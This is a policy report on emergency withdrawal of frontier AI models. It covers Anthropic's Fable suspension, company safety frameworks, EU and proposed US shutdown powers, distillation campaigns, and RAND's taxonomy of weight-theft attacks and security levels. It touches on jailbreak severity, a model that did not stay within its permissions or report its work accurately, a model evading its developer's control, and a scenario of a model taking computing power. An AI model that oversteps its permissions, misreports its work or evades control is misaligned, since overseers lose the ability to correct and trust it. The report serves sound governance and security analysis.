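Anthropic withdrew a hosted model from users worldwide within hours of an order. This is good evidence that a withdrawal can be carried out quickly, even for a product that the company says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Willison's log is weaker evidence of exactly how fast Fable was withdrawn, because he tested only one account through Anthropic's own API. Press reports agree that Fable was offline by about 10 p.m., but his log can't show when the last user lost access or whether the cloud partners' customers lost it at the same time.

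Anthropic may also have spent part of the 4 hours and 38 minutes on things other than switching off the model. Amodei and his colleagues were still arguing with officials after learning that the controls were coming, and the company had to work out what the letter required. The technical work could have taken much less time. The decision took longer than the shutdown, with about a day passing between Jassy's warning and Lutnick's letter, even though the officials treated the matter as an emergency.

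OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o was a less drastic measure than Anthropic's suspension of Fable, but it took longer to carry out. OpenAI needed about 24 hours because it had to move a huge number of conversations to another version without breaking the service, while Anthropic could simply stop answering requests. A developer facing a fast-moving danger may therefore have to suspend a model first and work out a more precise fix afterwards.

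The government had chosen a user-based restriction, one of the milder measures in the table, but it became a full suspension because Anthropic couldn't tell which users it applied to. Anthropic already blocked use from within China, but a person's location doesn't reveal their citizenship. The overreach annoyed some people who generally favour export controls. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* quotes Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, complaining that the order stopped even Canadian and British employees of Anthropic from doing research.

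A few weeks earlier, the government had asked Anthropic to end one global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it did so quickly. That cut worked because Anthropic knew which customer to remove. A developer can cut off a particular group of users only if its records show who belongs to that group. After the suspension, the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such checks would make the next selective order easier to follow, but every user would have to hand over more personal information, even if no such order came.

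The suspension didn't test what happens when a copy of the weights has leaked, and it couldn't take back answers users had saved between 9 and 12 June.

### Why developers hesitate

Anthropic refused to pull Fable voluntarily, although it had been unusually open about the model's dangers. It had also said that governments should have the power to block unsafe deployments, provided they used a fair and transparent legal process, but it objected when a demand came. Some of its reasons would apply to any developer.

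A withdrawal hurts customers who did nothing wrong. When a company builds a product on a model, shutting down the model may break the product, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries this could kill people. The harm grows as more people come to depend on a model, and Microsoft and Meta withdrew Tay and Galactica before many people could. O'Brien and colleagues also fear that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once it is part of many other products. Fable was only three days old when the order came, and Anthropic had other models that customers could switch to. A suspension after a year of use, or of every Claude model at once, would have been far more disruptive.

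The developer also loses money. It may owe refunds, and some contracts promise that the service will be available for a minimum share of the time. The timing was bad for Anthropic, which had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, after investors valued it at $965 billion. Bove pointed out that investors would now have to consider the risk of the government switching off its models again.

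Competition makes these losses worse. If a cautious company withdraws its model, less cautious ones can take its customers, and users who want the dangerous ability may find it elsewhere. This gives each company a reason to wait for the others to act first. In the Fable case, though, the order also affected a rival. According to Techzine, OpenAI responded by planning a staggered release of its GPT-5.6 models.

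When the evidence is uncertain, a company that already has all these reasons to wait also has a respectable argument for waiting. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, nobody could release a frontier model again. This seems right, since developers don't yet know how to make a model that nobody can jailbreak. But a company that was wrong about the danger would make the same argument, and outsiders would struggle to tell within 90 minutes whether it was right. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting the consumer product ahead of safety. The evidence published since then favours Anthropic on the jailbreak, but a company with so much to lose shouldn't be the only judge of the danger.

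Refusing a small correction can also lead to a larger one. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. That account may suit the government, but a short voluntary pause would probably have harmed Anthropic less than losing its best public model for 18 days.

### Preparing for a withdrawal

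Much of this hesitation comes from having to settle everything during the emergency. A developer can settle some of it beforehand.

The developer can start by giving customers a fallback. Willison's error message named an older model that still worked, and since its return Fable has sent the requests it blocks to that model, Opus 4.8. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts require customers in safety-critical fields to keep a fallback, which could be an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. They also want the contracts to allow emergency withdrawals, so that the developer doesn't bring back a dangerous model to keep a promise of constant service. A fallback may not suit every product. For example, an application that sends very long documents will break if the older model can take in less text at once.

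Companies could also share the cost of withdrawing a model. O'Brien and colleagues mention the mutual insurance clubs through which shipowners cover one another's large losses. AI developers could set up a similar club that pays part of a member's losses when it has to pull a model, with rules to stop members from taking advantage of the others. This would address the fear of losing money more directly than another promise to be responsible.

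Someone must have the authority to act at any hour. In O'Brien and colleagues' scenario about the model that takes computing power, an automatic rule suspends most access once customers mark more than 3 percent of answers as unsatisfactory. By 5 a.m. the security team suspects a hack, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader checks the written plan and shuts down the rest of the service without waiting for them. O'Brien and colleagues also cite the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line could pull to stop the line. They suggest a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for shutdown, because giving more people the power to act leads to more false alarms.

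A written plan can still fail the first time somebody uses it, so they want staff to practise. Rehearsals would also provide better measurements than the Fable case did. A developer could create test accounts in its app, on its programming interface and with every cloud partner, run a script like Willison's on all of them, and then withdraw a test model without warning the partners. The execution time would be the time until the last account stopped getting answers.

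Rehearsals can't settle whether a danger is serious enough to act on. For jailbreaks, Anthropic proposed a severity scale that it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do.
- **Breadth of capability gain:** how many different harmful tasks the same technique unlocks.
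- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone can find or obtain the technique.

The Amazon jailbreak scores low on some of these criteria and high on others. If Anthropic's tests are right, the capability gain was close to zero and the breadth was small. But the technique worked with a very simple request, which suggests a high score for ease, and anyone could find it once the press had described it. Its overall rating therefore depends on how the scale combines the four scores. Amazon's finding was minor by the draft's definition of a severe jailbreak. According to SecurityBrief UK, a severe jailbreak has to give users something they couldn't already get from common tools, or make a harmful task much quicker, cheaper or less dependent on skill.

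Measuring against what is already available makes sense, but it means the standard keeps changing. The draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used piece of software. A model that found it before it became public would have given attackers a great advantage, but finding it now gives them none because ordinary scanning tools can do the same. One careless developer could also lower the standard for everyone by releasing a model that helps with some kind of attack. Jailbreaks that unlock the same help in other companies' models would then count as less severe, even though total harm may be rising.

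The scale also needs to be acceptable to people who don't trust Anthropic. Techzine described the company as trying to write a rulebook for the whole industry, and Anthropic has an interest in how others define a serious jailbreak because it has just lost its best model over a disputed one. It may be better for an industry body to set the scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, proposed its own rating system in November 2026. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, and it resembles CVSS, a standard scale for rating software vulnerabilities.

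A score is only useful in an emergency if it is tied to a specific response. Anthropic has promised to begin preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe class of jailbreaks, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. But its example of that class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banking systems, and by then it would be too late to prevent serious harm. A more useful trigger would be evidence that a jailbreak makes such an attack possible, tied to a measure from the table and a time limit for carrying it out.

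## Who can order a withdrawal

A trigger and a time limit for withdrawal help only if somebody has to act on them. Developers have publicly promised to hold models back in certain circumstances, but most of these promises concern unreleased models. Governments have begun to claim the power to switch models off.

### What developers promise

The largest developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions each ability calls for. Almost all the firm commitments in these frameworks are about release. Withdrawing a model is more disruptive than delaying a new one, because it breaks customers' products.

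In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions or report its own work accurately. The company's head of safety systems said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The decision was sensible, but it didn't take away a model that customers were already using. A developer could keep every promise it made about release and still have promised nothing about what it would do if it learned of a danger a month later.

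Anthropic used to promise more. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Under the 2024 version, Anthropic would also take a deployed model offline and replace it with a less capable one if the model crossed a danger threshold and even interim protections couldn't control the risk.

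Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped these promises. The July update, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), commits the company to delay development and deployment in only two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor, and the second is when all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Otherwise it "would strongly consider pausing". The policy contains no express promise to withdraw a model already in use.

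It does require Anthropic to keep reviewing such models. Every three to six months, the company publishes a risk report on everything it has deployed that must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve. But Anthropic hasn't committed to any particular response if a review finds that a model's risks outweigh its benefits.

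Anthropic justified the change by arguing that a developer who pauses alone may make the world less safe, because the companies with the weakest protections would then set the pace. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had simply broken its word, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. Anthropic's argument applies much better to a long pause in research than to an emergency withdrawal, because a company that takes one dangerous model offline for two weeks can continue its research and keep selling its other models, as Anthropic did in June.

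OpenAI's main promise in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is that it "won't deploy" very capable models until it has built sufficient safeguards. For models at Critical, the highest danger level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

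This promise came under pressure in August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the company also announced it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, which may have been within the rules, since the framework lets work resume once the safeguards are adequate. But the company was revising its own standard while deciding whether Astra was safe to sell.

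OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. In it, the company commits to "take action to mitigate and contain incidents" if necessary, which could mean a withdrawal or something much milder. It also records the conditions under which its reasons for thinking a model safe might stop holding. Those conditions would make good triggers for a withdrawal, but OpenAI doesn't promise to use them that way.

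xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) has the most explicit language, naming the measure and describing when to use it. If running a system would "materially and unjustifiably" increase a risk, xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" until it has a more targeted response. But "may" leaves xAI free to do nothing, and the company decides for itself whether an increase in risk is unjustifiable.

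The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires an approved safety case, a written argument that the risks are acceptable, before the general release of a model with critical capabilities. Staff can revise the case after release, but Google does not explicitly promise to withdraw the model if the revised case fails. Under Meta's February 2025 *Frontier AI Framework*, the company holds back a model it rates "high" risk until it has reduced the risk, and stops developing one it rates "critical". Meta has often published its models' weights, and release is the only decision a developer fully controls for an open-weight model.

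The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models is stronger on this point because it lists withdrawing or recalling a model among the steps a company should take, as necessary, when risks are no longer acceptable. xAI refers to the code repeatedly, but its own list of steps for that situation omits withdrawal and recall. The list includes limiting features to trusted users and repeating the risk assessment.

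### The European Commission's power

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the Union's executive, request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may do so where "necessary and appropriate", and a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's definitions, which were written for AI systems, withdrawal means stopping further supply, while recall also means getting back or disabling what customers already have.

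The Commission would normally take several steps before ordering a withdrawal. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a danger, and it can demand documents from the provider and evaluate the model. It may then open what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and leave the model on the market.

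This procedure suits a danger that develops over months, such as a model that manipulates people in ways that only large studies reveal. It seems much too slow for a fast cyberattack unless officials skip most of it, which they could do because the Act makes the dialogue optional.

The Commission has had powers to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, but it doesn't appear to have used Article 93 against any model. Its authority also covers only the European market. A company that obeyed could keep offering the model in the United States or India, and a European user might access it through a server there.

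### What American law allows

The United States has already brought about a withdrawal, but it used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreigners. The June 2026 order to Anthropic therefore applied only to foreign nationals. This makes export controls a poor tool against a model that is dangerous in anyone's hands, because an American criminal could have kept using Fable if Anthropic had been able to tell which users were foreign.

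The two main state laws give officials information but no power to switch a model off. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. A theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so developers don't have to report other thefts under that heading. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but shortens the 15-day reporting deadline to 72 hours.

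California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models, before starting training, to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". The bill defined this as stopping the training, the model and all its derivatives, but only those "controlled by a developer", so the duty did not cover published weights. Supporters of open models had worried that nobody could publish weights if the law made developers responsible for shutting down every copy. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and might give the public a false sense of security.

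A court could also order a developer to stop. Florida has sued OpenAI and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. The state's demands include a ban on developing new models without additional safeguards, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). That demand would not affect OpenAI's existing models.

### The FRONTIER Act

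Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would create a US emergency power designed for AI models. He introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the bill still before two House committees in early September.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the act, such as help with a biological weapon that isn't publicly available, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The Secretary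 could limit an order to particular people, uses or channels of access, and could apply it to a model the developer uses only internally.

An order would go through two stages:

- **Provisional order:** The Secretary can issue this on a preliminary judgment. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lapses after 45 days at most, and the Secretary can't repeat it without materially different facts.
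- **Final order:** This requires a written finding with evidence and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time with a new finding.

Every order would have to describe the danger, set a timetable for compliance and state the conditions for lifting it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June gave no reasons.

A developer would have ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, but the Secretary or an officer the Secretary appoints would hold it. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review the order until a final order replaced it. A provisional order could have covered the whole 18-day suspension of Fable. If the Secretary had then let the order lapse, a judge might never have considered whether the evidence supported it.

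The bill would also affect the argument Anthropic made in June, that weaker models could find the same software flaws. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible from "a source other than a foundation model". Kimi K2.7, the downloadable Chinese model that found those flaws, is a foundation model, so the exclusion wouldn't cover its answers. Anthropic might still argue that anything people can get from a free model is publicly available assistance. The drafters were probably trying to stop developers from using each other's models as an excuse, but the rule could lead to the suspension of a model that adds very little danger.

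The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An export-control order issued for that reason would become unenforceable. Officials could probably get around this by giving another reason, such as keeping technology away from China.

A rival proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security instead. It would also require developers to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). A company that has never prepared for a shutdown may take days to obey an order meant to take effect at once.

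### Where an order stops

If a model turns out to give reliable help with a dangerous pathogen and its developer doesn't want to withdraw it, how much a withdrawal order can achieve depends on who is running the model.

| Rule | Hosted by the developer | Running on a partner's cloud | Already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | The developer can switch it off but has rarely promised to | The developer needs technical control or a contract | The developer can only stop offering the file |
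| Article 93 | The provider must end access in the EU | The provider must get its partner to stop | The provider can stop supply but can't disable private copies |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer needed a working shutdown | Covered if the developer controlled the copy | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The order binds the developer | It also binds a partner who knows of it and acts with the developer | It doesn't bind an independent user |

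The hosted model is the easy case. Anthropic complied with the June order within hours, even though it disagreed with it.

Withdrawing a model from a partner's cloud is harder because the developer may not be able to switch off the partner's copy. The FRONTIER Act deals with this quite well. A cloud company that knew of the order and kept serving the model with the developer would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who broke the order wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run such a model, which might have helped even against a customer who ignored the order.

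No rule in the table applies to a student who downloaded the weights last month and runs them at home. An order under the FRONTIER Act can cover versions that somebody has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, but a separate clause determines who must obey it. The student isn't acting with the developer, so she can keep running the model. A legislature could make it a crime to possess the weights, but the police would then have to find every copy, including those in other countries, and a thief's copy would be no easier to find.

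The bill also covers a model that someone later trains substantially on the suspended model's outputs. This would stop the developer from rebuilding the same abilities under a new name. It wouldn't stop an unrelated company abroad, and it doesn't automatically cover a model that a rival finished training before the order.

### Should governments have this power?

Supporters of a power to suspend argue that a developer has too much at stake to judge its own model fairly. Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted in KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*, welcomed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but said that safety "should not be left purely in the hands of the developers". He wanted independent, government-approved regulators to verify it. Anthropic's policy is some evidence for his view, since the company removed its promise to pause when competition made it harder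 to keep, and a company can't remove a law in the same way.

Government action could also solve the problem that Anthropic gave as its reason, because a cautious developer wouldn't lose customers to less cautious ones if all of them had to meet the same standard. Anthropic also recommends that third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. But these points support general rules rather than an emergency order against one company. After such an order, the company's customers move to its rivals, and the public gains very little if those rivals sell equally dangerous models.

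Officials may also know things that a developer doesn't. An intelligence agency might learn that a hostile group is using a model through an ordinary-looking customer. The government could tell the company and let it act, but some evidence may be too secret to share, and the company might interpret the evidence differently.

One argument against the power is that restrictions would let China overtake the United States. CBS News reported that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, said the companies should manage any safety risks themselves and that the warnings were "becoming a panic". Trump has also dismissed calls for stronger guardrails. Their position is hard to reconcile with their actions in June, when Trump's administration forced the suspension of Fable and Sacks defended it. The argument about China is also weaker against a short suspension of one model than against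 a general slowdown, because the developer keeps its weights, staff and research.

The risk of mistakes and abuse is a better objection. A president could use a suspension to punish a company that had criticised him, or to help a competitor, and secret evidence would make such abuse hard to prove. Even an honest official may panic. The published evidence on the Fable jailbreak suggests that the government overreacted, and millions of people lost a useful product as a result. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary of Commerce to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but not to get that official's agreement. The Secretary could also issue a provisional order without any technical assessment.

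These dangers matter more the longer a bad order can last. A mistaken two-day suspension is a nuisance for most customers, but many people could die if a justified one comes two days late. That is a good reason to let officials act first and prove their case afterwards, but not to keep the courts away for up to 45 days. In ordinary federal cases, a restraining order issued without hearing the other side expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Congress could apply a similar limit here and let a judge see the secret evidence in private. The Secretary could still suspend a model within hours, but would have to persuade a judge within two weeks.

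## How weights and access are stolen

A withdrawal order alone doesn't stop people who took the model or its abilities without permission. The developer can shut out those who still depend on its servers, but others can keep using what they took.

### Three kinds of loss

The least serious loss is unauthorised use of a hosted model. An intruder gets access with a stolen password, a false identity or through a careless partner, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can end this by cancelling the intruder's credentials, or by withdrawing the model if it can't tell which credentials those are.

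Distillation is harder to undo. Withdrawing the original model stops a competitor from collecting more answers, but the competitor keeps the answers it already has and the model it trained on them. The copy is usually imperfect, since it learns mainly what the prompts covered.

Theft of the weights is the worst loss, and withdrawing the deployed model can't undo it. The thief gets the whole model, including abilities that are blocked in the public version.

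### The Mythos Preview case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. A small group from a private Discord chat gained access the same day. The group guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), which relied on a Bloomberg report of 21 April. An employee of an Anthropic contractor seems to have helped. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that the group knew the pattern because hackers had earlier taken data from Mercor, an AI training startup.

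The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. It had been using Mythos regularly for two weeks and reportedly still had access when the article came out. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected. The group said it had acted out of curiosity, and Bloomberg reported that it hadn't used the model for cyberattacks.

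Nothing in these reports suggests that the group copied the weights. It was using a model that ran on servers it didn't control, so the developer could stop it by cutting off access, but only after learning about the misuse. The public found out because the group talked to a journalist, and a criminal gang or an intelligence agency would have had good reason to keep quiet.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. This seems right, and any plan to release a dangerous model only to trusted organisations has the same problem, because each new partner brings its own staff and contractors. Lindner also said that if a random Discord group had got in, China already had too. That is a guess, although White House officials reportedly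 suspected something similar by June.

### Copying a model through its answers

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but American companies object when competitors distil those models in breach of the terms of use. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

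The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which wouldn't look strange for a busy programmer. Anthropic recognised the campaigns by comparing accounts. Hundreds of them sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at one narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and synchronised their activity. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful for training a reasoning model.

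Blocking these users achieved little. The companies bought access from resellers who ran large networks of accounts, in one case more than 20,000 at once. The resellers replaced each account that Anthropic banned. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Withdrawing Claude from everyone would have stopped the collecting, but no company is likely to shut down its main product for that reason.

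The American government has since made the same accusation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported an April warning from Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory, listed in WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory named the three companies Anthropic had accused, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI.

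The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the advisory alleges that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train its Kimi K2 and K3 models. It also says that political leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage the practice but don't direct it. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies advised American developers to improve detection, change the answers they give suspected distillers and share intelligence with one another. These measures could reduce future copying but don't affect models that competitors have already trained.

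The evidence of large-scale distillation is fairly strong. Anthropic traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. According to Just Security, OpenAI separately told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's restrictions. But outsiders can't check the account records, and Anthropic uses the campaigns to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported.

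It is far less clear how much the Chinese models gained. A count of exchanges measures only what a company collected, and a model trained on 13 million answers may have learned most of its skills elsewhere. In Anthropic's tests in June, Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws as Fable, but the result doesn't show whether Kimi learned the skill from Claude, other sources or Moonshot's own work.

People also disagree about whether distillation is theft. CyberScoop points out that artists and authors are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission, which makes it awkward for those companies to complain when others train on theirs. This dispute matters legally but doesn't affect whether withdrawal works. If Moonshot distils a dangerous ability from a hosted model into its own model and publishes the weights, as it has published Kimi's, anyone can download that ability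 even after the hosted model is withdrawn. Anthropic warns that the copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

### RAND's list of attacks on weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), is the most detailed public study of how someone might steal weights. It sorts 38 attack vectors, or routes that could bring an attacker closer to the weights, into nine categories. The table gives one example from each category. RAND collected all of them except the human intelligence example, which comes from a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint.

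| Category | Vectors | An example from another field or from research |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Intruders got into LastPass, a password manager, through outdated software on an employee's personal computer |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | An attacker tricked his way into Uber's systems in 2022 with messages aimed at staff |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Attackers breached DigiNotar, a firm that vouched for websites' identities, and exposed hundreds of thousands of Iranians' Google accounts |
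| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | A Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted memory stick holding security plans in the street |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Researchers recovered a small part of the weights of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Malicious software crossed on USB sticks to computers with no internet connection |
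| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Attackers posing as night cleaners installed keystroke recorders at a bank in London |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | A breach at the software supplier SolarWinds affected Microsoft, Intel and the Pentagon |
| Human intelligence | 5 | A Twitter employee passed on private data about critics of Saudi Arabia for hundreds of thousands of dollars |

Most of these vectors are only one step in a theft. An attacker might steal a password, use it to get into an internal network, look for a forgotten backup of the weights and then try to copy it out. Some attacks that pick up electrical or acoustic signals leaking from a computer can also provide one such step. Even if these signals are too slow to carry a file of several terabytes, they can carry the tiny key that decrypts it.

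Two of the AI-specific vectors, distillation and model extraction, use only the model's answers. In model extraction, an attacker tries to calculate the original weights from enough answers. RAND's experts rated this anywhere from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". The OpenAI example in the table shows that attackers can recover some of a model's weights this way, but they would need far more than the researchers recovered to run the model.

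RAND's main conclusion is that a strong defence against one category of attack doesn't make up for a weak defence against another. A company could encrypt everything and still lose its weights to a bribed employee. Large security budgets don't guarantee safety either, since attackers have breached American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft.

### Attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attacks into five classes by the skill and resources behind them. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, that describes the protection needed to stop it.

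| Level | Attacks it should stop | Who might carry them out |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, or experienced hackers attacking at random |
| SL2 | Professional attacks of moderate effort | Individual professional hackers, or capable groups with little interest in this particular target |
| SL3 | Attacks by crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
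| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading cyber powers | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same agencies, when a government wants one target above almost all others |

The difference between SL4 and SL5 lies mostly in how high a priority the target is for a state. The leading states can run more than 100 standard operations a year, according to RAND, but they reserve their full effort for a handful of targets. Security that is adequate for a company's current model can therefore be inadequate for its next one, if the new model is valuable enough for a government to give it higher priority.

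RAND's security levels first cover insider threats at SL3, although RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2. A company at SL2 might keep out most professional hackers and still have no good protection against its own staff.

States also have more zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and so has had no days to fix. An attacker with two zero-days may get past one barrier and be caught at the next, but one with 50 may be able to get past every barrier. RAND therefore calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

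In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve with existing methods. It also thought that standard products and practices could not protect any company's internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Some of its experts disagreed, and their views ranged from believing that SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker to believing that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

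### How far to trust the estimates

RAND's estimates of which attackers can carry out which attacks come mainly from interviews with 32 experts. Six worked on information security for governments, six were prominent industry security specialists, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies, four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialised in insider threats. They scored how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (hardly feasible) to 5 (highly feasible). RAND showed them draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could argue with one another.

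Each score estimates whether the most capable attackers in a class could, in a single operation, carry out that step against an average technology company with only SL1 security. The step counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker doesn't obtain them. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a theft from OpenAI or Google is likely.

A low score isn't very reassuring either, because attackers can try more than once. If a state runs 20 independent operations, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent.

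The experts mostly agreed about amateurs and criminals but disagreed much more about states, particularly about attacks through leaked signals and how many zero-days a state can use. States are also the attackers a frontier developer has most reason to worry about. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, so some scores may rest on a few opinions. RAND calls the result a "center of mass" of opinion and doesn't claim it is a measured probability.

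Expert judgment was probably still the best method available. A study that counted only public cases would miss most attacks by states, which often go undiscovered for years. Several of RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-tier operations they knew of had never become public, but nobody else can check those cases. RAND overruled experts when the public record contradicted them, such as when they called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out. It had no similar way to catch an expert who overestimated what a secretive agency could do.

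The scores are also more than two years old, and AI has since changed what a weak attacker can do. RAND reported that a single zero-day could cost between $10,000 and $2.5 million. According to The Next Web, the AI model Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in testing, and Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look for some overnight and had working exploits by morning. An amateur with a similar model might belong in a higher attacker class than the one RAND assigned. Developers can use the same models to find and fix their own flaws, so the overall effect could be to make weights more secure or less.

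### What attackers have taken so far

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The clear case is LLaMA, a language model that Meta shared in February 2023 with researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download. The more doubtful case is a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

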